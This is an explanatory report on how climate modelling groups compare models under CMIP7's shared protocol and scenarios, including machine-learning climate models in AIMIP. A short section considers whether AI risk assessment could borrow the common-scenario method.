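# Climate model intercomparison and common scenarios, and whether AI risk assessment could use the same method

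## Climate models, scenarios and why modelling groups compare results

In a climate model intercomparison, many research groups run the same experiments on their own climate models, using the same input data, and publish the output in the same format. If one group's model produces three degrees of warming and another's produces five, the inputs cannot explain the difference, so the groups can look for its cause in how they built their models. An agreed set of such experiments is called a model intercomparison project (MIP). The main series for global climate models is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which dates from the mid-1990s and is now in its seventh phase, CMIP7. "Coupled" means that the simulated ocean and atmosphere affect each other.

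Governments see the results mostly through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) write in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* that CMIP has played a central role in every IPCC report since the project began.

### What a climate model computes

An Earth system model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, ocean, land, ice and, often, the carbon cycle. The program divides the planet into a three-dimensional grid of boxes and stores values for temperature, wind, moisture and other quantities in each box. It then steps forward in time, and at each step it applies the laws of fluid motion and thermodynamics to calculate how much air, water and heat pass between neighbouring boxes, and how much radiation enters and leaves. Researchers simulate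 a century or more of weather and treat its averages and extremes as the simulated climate.

A forcing is an outside influence on the climate that researchers give to a climate model as input, such as greenhouse gas concentrations or the aerosol (fine particles and droplets) from a volcanic eruption. Researchers can reconstruct past forcings from measurements, ice cores and other records. For future forcings, they must make assumptions about what people will do. They turn these assumptions into emissions with an integrated assessment model, which represents the economy, energy and land use. A projection for 2100 therefore involves three steps, from assumptions about society to emissions, from emissions to forcings, and from forcings to the climate's response.

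*Earth Virtualization Engines* (2023) gives a typical grid spacing of about 100 kilometres for climate models, so a single number represents the average over about 10,000 square kilometres, a quarter of the area of Switzerland. According to *Earth System Modeling 2.0* (2017), the motions that matter in stratocumulus, a common type of low cloud, are about 10 metres across or less, and global grids will not resolve them in the foreseeable future. Even a one-kilometre grid would need about 510 million tiles for every vertical level.

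Modellers represent processes too small for the grid with parameterizations, formulas that estimate the combined effect of those processes from grid-box averages. A cloud parameterization, for example, might use a box's mean temperature and humidity to estimate how much of the sky is covered by cloud. The physics does not determine a single right formula. An early scheme by Arakawa and Schubert (1974) treated individual clouds as rising plumes. *Weather and Climate Without Fluid Mechanics* (2026) describes other theorists who ignore the interactions between clouds, or treat cloud as either present or absent. Each of these simplifications is defensible, and even a competent group has to choose some simplification.

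The formulas also contain numbers that observations constrain only loosely. Modellers adjust, or "tune", these numbers until the simulated planet matches certain facts about the real one. The most common target is the balance between the energy arriving from the sun and the energy leaving for space. Each group usually has its own way of reaching this target, according to the IPCC's *Framing, Context and Methods* (2021). One group may alter cloud properties and another the reflectivity of the ocean. Of 29 groups in CMIP6, the previous phase, 25 reported that they did not tune for equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming once carbon dioxide has doubled and the climate has settled. So two groups can both match today's climate and still get different amounts of warming, without either having made a mistake.

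A little algebra shows why clouds matter so much here. Duffy, Medeiros and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbing parameters to understand cloud contributions to climate change*, write the sensitivity as

ECS = −ΔF / λ

where ΔF is the extra energy that doubled carbon dioxide holds in the climate system, in watts per square metre, and λ is the change in the planet's energy balance for each degree of warming. λ is negative, because a warmer planet loses more heat to space. It is also a sum of parts, one of them the cloud feedback, meaning the effect of changes in cloud as the planet warms. Take round numbers for illustration: with ΔF at 4 and λ at −1.3, the eventual warming is about 3°C. Now let the cloud feedback be larger by 0.5. λ becomes −0.8, and the warming is 5°C. A modest difference over clouds turns into a very large one over the climate.

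*Weather and Climate Without Fluid Mechanics* points out that forty years of ever larger simulations have not narrowed the spread in either cloud feedback or climate sensitivity. The cloud formulas may be more to blame than the grid. Advocates of kilometre-scale grids, including *Earth Virtualization Engines*, expect finer resolution to improve the simulations substantially. The forty-year record is weaker evidence against them than it looks, because it comes from grids far too coarse to resolve a single cloud. For now, modelling groups have to approximate clouds, and they do so in different ways.

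### Four sources of spread

Published climate projections diverge for four reasons. To distinguish these reasons, researchers use ensembles, which are sets of runs that they compare or average together. The runs may come from many climate models or from one model started many times.

A climate projection starts with a scenario. Nobody knows what people will emit over the coming decades, and a better understanding of physics would not help, because emissions depend on choices that societies have yet to make. Researchers therefore run each climate model on several scenarios. In CMIP6 these came from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five accounts of how society could develop this century.

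Climate models also differ in structure, which includes their equations, their numerical methods and the form of their parameterizations. When every group uses the same forcings, the differences in results that come from these choices are structural disagreement. CMIP assembles an ensemble of many climate models, which makes this disagreement visible.

The adjustable settings inside a given structure are a third source, which researchers can test by varying the settings of one climate model. Duffy and colleagues analysed 262 versions of an American atmosphere model, CAM6, that differed only in the values of 45 settings for clouds and aerosols, each varied within a range that experts considered plausible. Every version ran twice, once with present-day sea surface temperatures and once with the sea 4°C warmer everywhere, and the change between the two runs gave the cloud feedback. After discarding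 versions whose energy balance differed too much from that of the standard version, they had 206 left. The cloud feedback across these spanned 1.22 watts per square metre per degree, compared with 0.85 across separately built atmosphere models in a similar experiment.

Changing the settings of one climate model therefore spread the results at least as widely as switching between models did. The similarity in size is partly luck, since wider or narrower ranges for the settings would have given a different spread, and Duffy and colleagues say they had no prior reason to expect it. They also found that changed settings did not cause the substantial rise in cloud feedback between CAM5 and CAM6.

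The last source is natural variability. The climate system is chaotic, so two runs of one climate model that start from slightly different states soon produce different weather, and later different sequences of warm and cool years. Groups measure this effect by running the same model many times from slightly different starting states. The effect can be large locally. In an IPCC example from northern South America, two runs of the same model under the same scenario ended the century 1°C apart by chance alone.

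The largest source of uncertainty depends on what is being projected. For global average temperature, chance adds little, and most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of scenario and differences in how climate models respond. The warming projected under different scenarios still overlaps for decades. Between 2041 and 2060, the slowest-warming run on the highest-emission pathway warms less than the fastest-warming run on the lowest. By the end of the century, the choice of scenario outweighs the other sources. For regional rainfall, the choice of scenario often matters less than the choice of climate model.

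A shared scenario removes only one of the four sources of spread in the results. If each group submits a single run, the remaining spread still mixes the effects of model structure, settings and chance. This is one reason CMIP's organizers press groups to submit several runs of the same experiment.

### From AMIP to CMIP7

Weather forecasters were comparing their simulations in an organized way by the 1970s. Climate researchers started later, and their early comparisons showed large disagreements. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)* (Durack, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a project begun in 1982 that compared only the models' radiation code, which one might expect to be settled physics. For heat radiation under a clear sky, the codes differed by 30 to 70 watts per square metre, many times the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Later in the decade, a project named FANGIO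 imposed the same change in sea surface temperature on 19 versions of atmosphere models. Their climate sensitivities differed widely, and the researchers traced most of the difference to clouds.

In 1989 the United States Department of Energy set up a permanent centre for comparing climate models at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) began. Every group simulated the years 1979 to 1988 with the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice, solar output and carbon dioxide concentration. The laboratory supplied computer time, which gave many groups their first chance to run their atmosphere model for more than a year. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut, 2020) reports that 31 modelling groups, almost the entire field, had taken part by 1995.

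AMIP fixed sea temperatures in advance, so it could not be used to project future warming. Such projections required coupled models, in which the ocean responds to the atmosphere. A workshop in October 1994 led to the first CMIP, and the project has become much larger since. The figures below come from Durack and colleagues.

| Phase | Planning began | Experiments | Data | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
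| AMIP1 | 1989 | 1 | about 1 gigabyte | Common sea temperatures for all atmosphere models |
| CMIP1 | 1995 | 1 | about 1 gigabyte | Ocean and atmosphere coupled, present-day climate |
| CMIP2 | 1997 | 2 | about 500 gigabytes | Carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year |
| CMIP3 | 2003 | 12 | 39 terabytes | Scenarios of future emissions, open data |
| CMIP5 | 2008 | 37 | 1.5 petabytes | Carbon cycle, forecasts for the next decade |
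| CMIP6 | 2013 | 322 | over 16 petabytes | 22 endorsed projects on special topics |

There was no formal CMIP4, because the organizers wanted CMIP5's number to match that of the IPCC's fifth report. CMIP and the IPCC are formally separate. CMIP coordinates experiments and the IPCC assesses the research that comes out of them, but the IPCC's needs have shaped the experiments. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues report that the IPCC approved a set of 40 emission scenarios in 2000, a year before its third report was due, and most modelling groups had time to run only two. From CMIP3 onwards, the scenario runs were part of CMIP itself. This put modelling groups under deadline pressure. CMIP5 took so much computing and staff time that it held up other research at the modelling centres, and the designers of CMIP6 moved the scenarios out of the compulsory core.

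The World Climate Research Programme oversees CMIP. One of its working groups, with members from the modelling centres, approves the design, and a smaller CMIP Panel does the planning. Since 2020, CMIP has also had a project office with full-time staff. None of these bodies can require a modelling group to run an experiment, and Durack and colleagues call participation in CMIP6 "totally elective". A group that wanted to join had to run the DECK, a small set of baseline experiments, and could then take on any number of special projects. The panel approved a special project only if at least eight groups had committed to run it. Before each new phase, the organizers ask the groups whether they want one. Most of the money comes from national funders with their own priorities, and Dunne and colleagues name the lack of lasting funding as a continuing weakness.

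Researchers disagree about whether the growth has been worthwhile. The climate scientist Bjorn Stevens, commenting in January 2025 in the public review of *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, argued that researchers had learned most of what there was to learn by CMIP3, and that CMIP5 mainly confirmed it. Ben Santer, a reviewer of the same paper who studies the human influence on climate, disagreed at least for his own field, saying that results from many climate models had given critical support to the IPCC's conclusion that human influence is unequivocal. The two views are compatible, because confirmation across many climate models is more useful for defending a finding than for discovering new physics. Even a very small experiment can lead to a discovery, as when FANGIO identified the cloud problem.

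CMIP7 reduces the workload for modelling groups. The panel has stopped endorsing special projects, though CMIP's website lists 42 that have registered. The panel also recommends a short, optional set of experiments, the Assessment Fast Track, to be run in time for the IPCC's next report.

### The corresponding problem in AI

Companies that develop AI systems also publish judgments about how likely their systems are to contribute to serious harm. We consider two kinds of danger here. Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to cause serious harm, for example by cyberattack. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's effective control, with no clear way to regain it. To estimate the risk of either, an assessor needs a risk model, an explicit calculation that leads from a scenario, through its steps, to the probability and size of a harm. Developers use different methods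 and assumptions, and not always a calculation that an outsider could follow. If one developer rates the risk of cyberattack from its system as low and another rates the risk from its own system as moderate, a reader cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the first system is safer or its developer assumed a less skilled attacker or a better-defended victim. Common scenarios would remove some of that ambiguity, as common forcings did for climate projections. However, climate modellers all simulate the same planet, whereas each AI developer assesses a different system, so both the assessor and the system assessed change from one report to the next.

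## The common protocol that every modelling group follows

Climate modelling groups agree in advance on more than a shared scenario. CMIP7 also has rules for how a group describes its model, which baseline experiments it runs, which input files it uses, and how it names and formats its results. Australia is taking part with its Earth system model, ACCESS-ESM1.6, according to Scimex's *Australia's climate future*. A group like Australia's has several months of work before its first experiment and more work after its last.

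### Registration and start-up

The group first registers its institution, its model and the grids on which it will publish data. It also fills in the Essential Model Documentation, a short standard description of how the model is built. Software checks the form and a person reviews it. Under CMIP's guidance for modelling groups, a group cannot publish data from a model without an accepted form. Dunne and colleagues report that users of earlier phases had complained about having to piece such descriptions together from journal articles, websites and databases. Most of the reviewers come from the modelling groups. In a June 2026 email update, CMIP (2026) was still asking for volunteers who could spare half an hour a week.

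Next, the group needs a stable climate to start from. It tunes the model and then runs it under the conditions of 1850 until the simulated climate has almost stopped drifting, which is called spin-up. The deep ocean can take thousands of years to settle, so groups usually stop before the model is perfectly balanced. CMIP7 doesn't prescribe a method for spin-up or a standard it must meet. Dunne and colleagues suggest only that any drift in surface temperature should be well below 1°C per century, the pace of historical warming. Groups did much better than that in CMIP6, where the largest drift in ocean heat among control runs was equivalent to about 0.06°C per century.

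### The DECK experiments

DECK stands for Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, the German word for climate. In CMIP7 it consists of eight experiments.

| Experiment | What the group does | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial control | Holds outside influences at 1850 conditions for centuries | Natural variability and leftover drift |
| Historical | Applies the reconstructed forcings of 1850 to 2021 | The response to real past forcings, for checking against observations |
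| 1% yearly rise | Raises carbon dioxide by 1% a year for 140 years and changes nothing else | The response to gradual change |
| Abrupt quadrupling | Quadruples carbon dioxide at once and holds it there | The response to a single large push |
| Observed ocean (AMIP) | Runs the atmosphere over observed sea temperatures and sea ice | Errors of the atmosphere model, free of errors from a simulated ocean |
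| Fixed ocean, control | Runs the atmosphere over the model's own pre-industrial sea temperatures and sea ice | The baseline for the next two runs |
| Fixed ocean, quadrupled carbon dioxide | Keeps the same sea and quadruples carbon dioxide | The forcing from carbon dioxide |
| Fixed ocean, human influences | Keeps the same sea and applies present-day human influences | The combined forcing from human activity |

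In the control run, greenhouse gases, human-made aerosols and land use stay at their 1850 values. Because solar and volcanic activity in a single year may be untypical, CMIP supplies solar data averaged over two solar cycles, from 1850 to 1873, and volcanic data averaged over 1850 to 2021. Switching from the control run to a historical run with a very different amount of volcanic aerosol could itself start a drift. CMIP asks each group to run the control for at least 100 years before branching other experiments from it, and to continue it for as long as the longest of them. If the control warms by 0.05°C in a century with no external cause, a researcher can subtract the same amount from the historical run.

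The two carbon dioxide experiments are deliberately artificial. In one, the concentration rises 1% a year, so it doubles in about 70 years and quadruples in about 140. Each doubling adds roughly the same forcing, so the forcing climbs at a nearly constant rate. The other, the abrupt run, quadruples the concentration on the first day. This gives a much clearer signal, and researchers use the run to estimate equilibrium climate sensitivity. CMIP7 recommends that groups continue it for 300 years instead of the earlier 150, to make the estimate more reliable.

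The fixed-ocean runs are there because the same rise in carbon dioxide does not produce the same forcing in every model. Each has its own radiation code and its own clouds. To measure the forcing, researchers compare the energy balance in two runs:

F = N(quadrupled CO₂) − N(control)

where N is the net energy entering the planet at the top of the atmosphere, in watts per square metre. The sea cannot warm in these runs, so the planet cannot restore its balance by giving off much more heat, and nearly all of the difference is forcing. F corresponds to ΔF in the formula for climate sensitivity, though it is about twice as large, because a quadrupling is two doublings. If one model warms more than another, researchers can now see whether its atmosphere traps more energy to begin with or its feedbacks amplify the warming more. CMIP6 only encouraged these three runs, and CMIP7 has moved them into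 the core.

Groups can run the historical experiment in two ways. In a concentration-driven run, the group gives its model the observed amount of carbon dioxide in the air. In an emissions-driven run, it supplies the emissions, and the simulated land and ocean determine how much stays in the air. CMIP7 encourages emissions-driven runs, partly because governments write climate policies in terms of emissions. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), who help to lead CMIP, give this reason in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*. UKESM's *Using Model Outputs* says the British group plans to drive its next model with emissions of both carbon dioxide and methane as standard.

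Emissions-driven runs are more realistic, but they keep fewer conditions the same across models. In CMIP6, their simulated carbon dioxide concentrations for 2014 ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 parts per million too high. If two runs warm by different amounts, the cause may be the carbon cycle, the climate's response, or both. A group can distinguish these causes by also running the experiment with prescribed concentrations.

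### Optional experiments and the shared archive

After the DECK, the group chooses what else to run. CMIP recommends a list called the Assessment Fast Track, which it drew from existing special projects. CMIP's experiment pages list 61 experiments from nine of these projects. Twenty-eight are versions of the seven CMIP7 scenarios, since each scenario has an emissions-driven and a concentration-driven form, with extensions beyond 2100. Three others repeat the historical period with only greenhouse gases, only aerosols or only natural influences, so researchers can work out how much each contributed to past warming. Another simulates cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight.

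Climate models produce raw output in whatever form their developers found convenient, so each modelling group has to convert its output to a common format. CMIP's Data Request lists the variables to save from each experiment, including about 130 baseline variables requested from all of them. The group writes each variable to a separate file, using CMIP's names, units and labels. Many groups do this with CMOR, a program built for the purpose. The files must also be laid out so that users can read a small part over the internet without downloading the rest. This work is tedious, but it lets a researcher run one analysis script on the output of thirty models.

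The group then publishes its files through the Earth System Grid Federation (ESGF), a worldwide network of data centres that host the files and share information about what they hold. Software checks every file against the standards, and the federation may remove files that fail. If someone finds a mistake later, the group records it in a public list of errors, withdraws the faulty data and issues a new version. The IPCC's data centre will keep a copy of the archive as it stands at the deadline for the next assessment report.

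CMIP can enforce its registration and file format requirements because a modelling group cannot publish without meeting them. It has less control over which experiments groups run. Dunne and colleagues call the DECK experiments mandatory, but CMIP's guidance says only that each model "is encouraged to contribute results" from them.

### What the protocol fixes and what it leaves free

CMIP7 fixes each experiment's definition and dates, the forcing datasets, and the variables and their names. The CMIP Forcings Task Team's *2025-10-14 update* (2025) lists the twelve historical forcing datasets, which include greenhouse gas concentrations, volcanic eruptions, solar output, land use, ozone, and emissions from burning vegetation. Each group chooses its own equations, tuning, spin-up, grid spacing, and number of runs.

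The CMIP protocol standardizes the inputs to each simulation and the outputs that groups report, but leaves open the choices on which competent modellers differ. If groups chose their own volcanic histories, it would be hard to tell whether a cool decade in one simulation came from the model or from the volcanoes. Prescribing a cloud formula as well would make the results agree more closely without improving anyone's understanding of clouds. The drawback of leaving these choices open is that many of them vary at once. A difference between two models' results shows that construction matters, but further experiments are needed to establish which part of it is responsible.

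An error in a shared input file also affects every group that uses it. In early 2026 a user looking at the ozone data noticed that the values jumped between the pre-industrial file and the start of the historical one. The corrected version had about 10% more ozone over the historical period. On 12 February, the leaders of the CMIP Panel advised groups that feed ozone data into their models to repeat the control, historical and observed-ocean runs if they could. Four days later, CMIP changed its advice about which file to use for the control. Another file, of emissions from burning vegetation in two of the future scenarios, contained only zeros. Comparing results would probably not have exposed either fault, because every group would have used the same bad file.

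Some groups lacked the resources to repeat their runs, so results for the historical experiment may use different versions of the ozone data depending on the group. CMIP has asked for runs of the experiment with both versions, since the difference between them would show how much the error matters. Groups also depart from the instructions for their own reasons. CMIP asks them to document this, but in mid-2026 it was still discussing where and how they should do so.

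### The burden on modelling centres

In CMIP6, 22 special projects each asked for their own experiments and data. The organizers combined the requests into one list to help the modelling centres, but the centres saw it as one enormous demand. The centres added to the pressure by trying to finish everything in time for the IPCC's sixth report. Most of the work fell on the people who build and run the models, while the scientific credit went to those who analysed the output. Dunne and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. It is hard to avoid when data are open, because the great benefit of CMIP is that researchers can study dozens of climate models without running any.

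CMIP no longer endorses special projects, so they can set their own timetables. The required core has grown slightly, with the addition of three fixed-ocean runs, which don't simulate the ocean. The historical run isn't a new requirement, because it was already compulsory in CMIP6, though formally outside the DECK. The savings therefore have to come from the optional part. Even so, Dingley and colleagues expect more than 30 centres to contribute over five million gigabytes of data.

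The changes do much less about credit. According to CMIP's guidance, facilities for citing a group's data are still under consideration. Some climate scientists have proposed a more thorough remedy: permanent services would take over the routine production of projections, leaving researchers free to do research. Dunne and colleagues reply that no modelling centre or country yet has the means to run such a service. The makers of the forcing datasets, on whom all the groups depend, also lack secure funding.

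CMIP7 has run late despite its smaller workload. The last of the historical forcing datasets came out in October 2025. In a survey the following month, about 14 centres said they intended to deliver their control and historical runs, along with the High and Very Low scenarios, by 1 July 2026, according to input4MIPs' *2026-02-12 update* (2026). The ozone correction followed, and the forcings for those two scenarios were not complete until mid-April. The archive was due to open for CMIP7 data on 11 May, then on 1 June. It was ready on 4 June but did not yet contain any CMIP7 data.

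Such delays also hold up other researchers. ISIMIP, a project that uses climate projections to study impacts on society and nature, asked the modelling groups in April for any historical runs they had already finished. Its coordinators wrote that they had "not yet given up the hope" of contributing to the next IPCC report.

Modelling groups had begun to submit data by the autumn. According to *All things CMIP7* (2026) from EERIE, a European project that simulates the ocean in fine detail, a seminar on 16 November covered simulations that groups had submitted to the archive or were about to submit, including some from a British high-resolution model. It is unclear how many of the 30 or more centres had published by then. Researchers working with CLIVAR, an international programme on climate and the ocean, will meet in Boulder, Taipei and Tokyo in January 2027 to analyse whatever is available.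 They give the IPCC's deadline as 15 March 2027, which leaves them about two months to write papers.

### Machine-learning climate models under the same protocol

A climate model doesn't have to be built from physical equations to run the AMIP experiment. In late 2024, Nikolay Koldunov of the Alfred Wegener Institute in Germany and Christian Lessig of the European weather centre ECMWF proposed a version for machine-learning models, which learn from past weather how the atmosphere behaves. These models can need as little as a thousandth of the computing that conventional ones do (Henn 2026, *Introducing AIMIP*), but at the time nobody had compared them over decades under common rules.

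*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the eight models that six groups submitted to the first round. The groups were the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Google Research, NVIDIA, the University of Maryland, the University of Washington with NVIDIA, and the ArchesWeather team. Some of their models step forward in time as a conventional climate model does. Google's NeuralGCM combines learned components with a physical simulation of air flow. NVIDIA's cBottle generates separate snapshots of weather that fit a given pattern of sea temperatures.

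Every model had to simulate the atmosphere from October 1978 to the end of 2024 using observed sea temperatures and sea ice, and each group had to submit five runs in CMIP's format. Machine-learning models could train only on the years 1979 to 2014 of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a forecasting model, which left 2015 to 2024 for testing. The organizers also withheld carbon dioxide as an input, because it has risen so steadily that a machine-learning model can infer the date from it. The model could then learn that a large El Niño occurs at a certain date instead of learning how the atmosphere responds to one. In extra runs, the groups made the sea 2°C and then 4°C warmer everywhere, which is well outside the conditions in the training data.

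The machine-learning models reproduced the average climate well. Most came closer to ERA5 than CM4, a conventional American model, did, and the best had roughly half CM4's error in near-surface temperature. They also reproduced the atmosphere's response to El Niño. NeuralGCM, Washington's DLESyM and the two ArchesWeather models followed the faster warming after 2014 fairly well, but cBottle, Ai2's ACE2.1 and Maryland's MD-1.5 did less well.

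With the sea 4°C warmer, the results diverged much further. Based on physical theory and conventional models, researchers expect about 4°C of warming over the ocean and more over land. DLESyM and the higher-resolution version of NeuralGCM came fairly close to this. The ArchesWeather models produced warming, but without the extra amount over land. ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 produced too little warming over the ocean and implausible cooling over land areas. Zhang (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature Warming*, had already found that some machine-learning models depart from the expected warming over land.

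AIMIP's rules may have contributed to one of these failures. An earlier version of ACE2 captured the historical warming trend, and Henn and colleagues think ACE2.1 probably lost this ability because the rules ban carbon dioxide as an input. The ban prevents a kind of cheating, but it also removes a real cause of climate change from the model's inputs. The result describes ACE2.1 under AIMIP's conditions, which its developers would not necessarily choose.

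The study went to a journal that reviews papers in public. An editor objected first, and would not let the review continue until the code and data were in permanent archives, which took two revisions. The first referee, in *Reviewer Comments on "AIMIP Phase 1"*, asked for major changes. The models differ in training, time step, choice of variables and treatment of output as well as architecture, so the comparison cannot show which architecture works better. DLESyM was trained on data up to June 2016, which included a year and a half of the decade that was meant to be unseen. The groups also applied the sea warming differently. Machine-learning models often need a value for "sea temperature" over land, and some groups raised it along with the real sea temperatures while others left it unchanged.

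The scoring is also open to criticism, because the machine-learning models were trained on ERA5 and then scored against it, whereas CM4's developers had not tuned it to that dataset. CM4 was also the only conventional model in the comparison, with a single run that ended in 2014. The lower errors are therefore weak evidence that machine-learning models are better climate models in general. The poor results under a warmer sea are harder to dismiss. The treatment of land values does not by itself explain them, because ACE2.1 and NeuralGCM treat those values similarly but gave opposite results over land.

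The second referee was much more favourable, and wrote on the discussion page of *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) that the paper was ready to publish as it was. This referee suspected that the models with hardly any warming trend had made too little use of sea temperatures in training. Other researchers can test such ideas because the full dataset is public. PCMDI, the centre for comparing climate models at Lawrence Livermore, has already published its own evaluation of the submissions on its *AIMIP* page. AIMIP has so far used only one of the eight DECK experiments. Its organizers hope that later rounds will include a simulated ocean, which machine-learning models would need to run all eight and join CMIP itself.

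## How a shared climate scenario is built, from story to input file

The DECK experiments use forcings that researchers reconstructed from records or made deliberately artificial. To project the coming century, modelling groups all need the same forcings for years that have not happened yet. ScenarioMIP, a project within CMIP, supplies them. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the design for the current phase in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They define a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a coherent set of assumptions. Earth system models take a lot of computing time to run, so the design has only seven scenarios for the whole field.

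### Five societies and a matrix

Most of the work starts from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. These describe five imagined societies, chosen to differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be for people to adapt to a changed climate.

| Pathway | Society | Cutting emissions | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, Sustainability | Cooperative, with modest use of energy and materials | Easy | Easy |
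| SSP2, Middle of the road | Present trends broadly continue | Medium | Medium |
| SSP3, Regional rivalry | Nationalist and divided, with slow development | Hard | Hard |
| SSP4, Inequality | A capable elite and a poor majority | Easy | Hard |
| SSP5, Fossil-fuelled development | Rich and inventive, but dependent on fossil fuels | Hard | Easy |

SSP4 and SSP5 show why the scenarios need two axes. The rich society of SSP5 can afford sea walls and air conditioning, but its energy system runs on coal, oil and gas. In SSP4, the elite has the technology to cut emissions, but most people lack the money to protect themselves.

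The SSPs leave out new climate policy and any significant effects of climate change on development. *Health in the New Scenarios for Climate Change Research* acknowledges that this may be unrealistic, but researchers have to leave both out of the starting point to study them as results.

For CMIP6, researchers combined the five societies, or SSPs, with levels of radiative forcing, the extra energy that human influence traps in the climate system. O'Neill (2023), who helps lead ScenarioMIP, shows the combinations as a matrix, with the SSPs as columns and seven levels of forcing in 2100 as rows, from 1.9 to 8.5 watts per square metre. In the cell labelled SSP2-4.5, the "2" stands for the middle-of-the-road society and the "4.5" for 4.5 watts per square metre in 2100, slightly more than the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Modellers work out how SSP2 would develop without new climate policy,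 then add policies, such as a price on carbon, until the forcing comes down to 4.5.

Comparing cells along a row holds the climate roughly constant and changes the society, which shows how much of the harm depends on poverty or weak institutions. Comparing cells down a column holds the society constant and changes the climate, which shows what cutting emissions would achieve. Van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues (2014) write in *A new scenario framework for Climate Change Research* that the matrix was meant for such comparisons. Researchers took it up quickly, and O'Neill counted about 2,200 papers that used the SSPs between 2014 and 2021.

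### The sets that came before

In 1992 the IPCC published a set of scenarios called IS92, which focused on greenhouse gas emissions and covered the social changes behind them in less detail. The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES) of 2000 was meant to correct this with four storylines about population, economic growth and technology. It also included sulphur, which forms aerosol that cools the planet.

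SRES contained no explicit climate policies, so it was of little help to a government that wanted to know what a policy would achieve. It also made researchers work in sequence, because climate modellers needed the emissions data first and impact researchers then needed the modellers' results. For the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), from the early 2010s, researchers first fixed four levels of forcing (2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5), so climate modellers could start at once while other teams worked out what sort of society might produce each level.

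An RCP does not specify how many people will live on a flood plain or how rich they will be. The SSPs added this information, and their designers also wanted to cover a wider range of societies than SRES had. CMIP6 then combined SSPs with RCPs. By this time the process had become slow. Van Vuuren and colleagues report that five years passed between the first emissions figures, in 2015, and the last climate model runs, in 2020. By then, several of the projected years had already passed.

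The CMIP7 set starts from more recent emissions and drops scenarios with no climate policy, because most large countries now have some. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) describes the new starting point as current policy, which governments then strengthen, weaken or leave alone.

Each replacement creates a problem for people who use the results. *Climate change, malaria and neglected tropical diseases*, a review of health studies, found that the studies used such a mixture of scenarios that their conclusions generally could not be compared directly. The designers of CMIP7 did not try to match the forcings of CMIP6. They argue that the DECK is a better way to find out how climate models have changed between phases. That is true, but the DECK doesn't help a reader compare two malaria studies that used different scenarios.

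### One scenario from start to finish

The Medium scenario of CMIP7 begins as a few paragraphs of text. In it, governments keep the climate policies they were officially carrying out in 2025 at the same level for the rest of the century and add no new ones. A pledge counts only if a government has adopted policies to fulfil it, so countries miss their own 2030 targets. The scenario takes its social and economic assumptions from SSP2, in which incomes still differ greatly between countries and states cooperate only to some extent.

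Demographers and economists turn the story into figures for each country up to 2100. *Projecting Drivers of Human Vulnerability under the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* lists population, education, urbanization, economic growth and land use among the quantities projected. The population and economic figures were revised in 2024. Hausfather reports that the population of SSP2 now peaks at 10.1 billion around 2080 and is 9.9 billion in 2100, a billion more than in the 2013 version. Total economic output hardly changed, so the average person in 2100 is about a tenth poorer than before the revision.

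These figures go into an integrated assessment model. A larger population with higher incomes wants more electricity, transport and food. The model calculates which fuels and which land will meet that demand, given assumptions about technology costs and climate policy. Its output includes emissions of carbon dioxide, other greenhouse gases and air pollutants, along with the areas of cropland and forest.

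Two competent teams can derive different emissions from the same written description, so ScenarioMIP asked for several versions of each scenario. Seven teams, based in the United States, Italy, the Netherlands, Brazil, Austria, Germany and Japan, produced about 90 candidates (Kikstra, Högner and colleagues, 2026, *CMIP7-ScenarioMIP emissions set and probabilistic climate outcomes*). The organizers chose one marker scenario for each of the seven descriptions after discussing the selection with the CMIP Panel and likely users. The marker for Medium came from IMAGE, a Dutch integrated assessment model, and has the world still emitting 34 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100.

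Each team supplied one marker. This spreads the work and the credit, but comparing Medium with Low also means comparing two models, IMAGE and the Austrian team's MESSAGE. In the Low marker, forests and soils store about a third of the carbon dioxide removed from the air, while in the Japanese team's Low-to-Negative marker, machines and bioenergy plants remove nearly all of it. Some of this difference comes from the scenarios and some probably comes from the teams' methods. The other candidates would help separate the two, and the teams plan to publish adjusted emissions for them as well, but climate modellers will run only the markers.

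Researchers then join the marker to recorded emissions, a step they call harmonization. Suppose the records show that a region emitted 10 units of sulphur in 2023, but the integrated assessment model has 11. If researchers joined the two series without adjustment, sulphur would jump by 10%, and the climate model would respond to a change that never took place. So they adjust the projected series to match the record in 2023, separately for each pollutant, region and economic sector. *CMIP7 ScenarioMIP historical timeseries for harmonisation and simple climate model workflow* (2025) contains about 30,000 regional series, partly because each integrated assessment model divides the world into its own regions. The teams kept the scenarios close to current trends for 2024 and 2025, and the scenarios diverge from 2026 onwards.

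Integrated assessment models also leave out some minor gases. Researchers estimate the missing emissions from those of gases that the modelling team did report, a step called infilling. For example, they can infer a refrigerant's emissions from carbon dioxide emissions, using the relationship between the two in other scenarios (Nicholls, Kikstra and colleagues, 2025, *CMIP7 ScenarioMIP infilling database for simple climate model workflow*).

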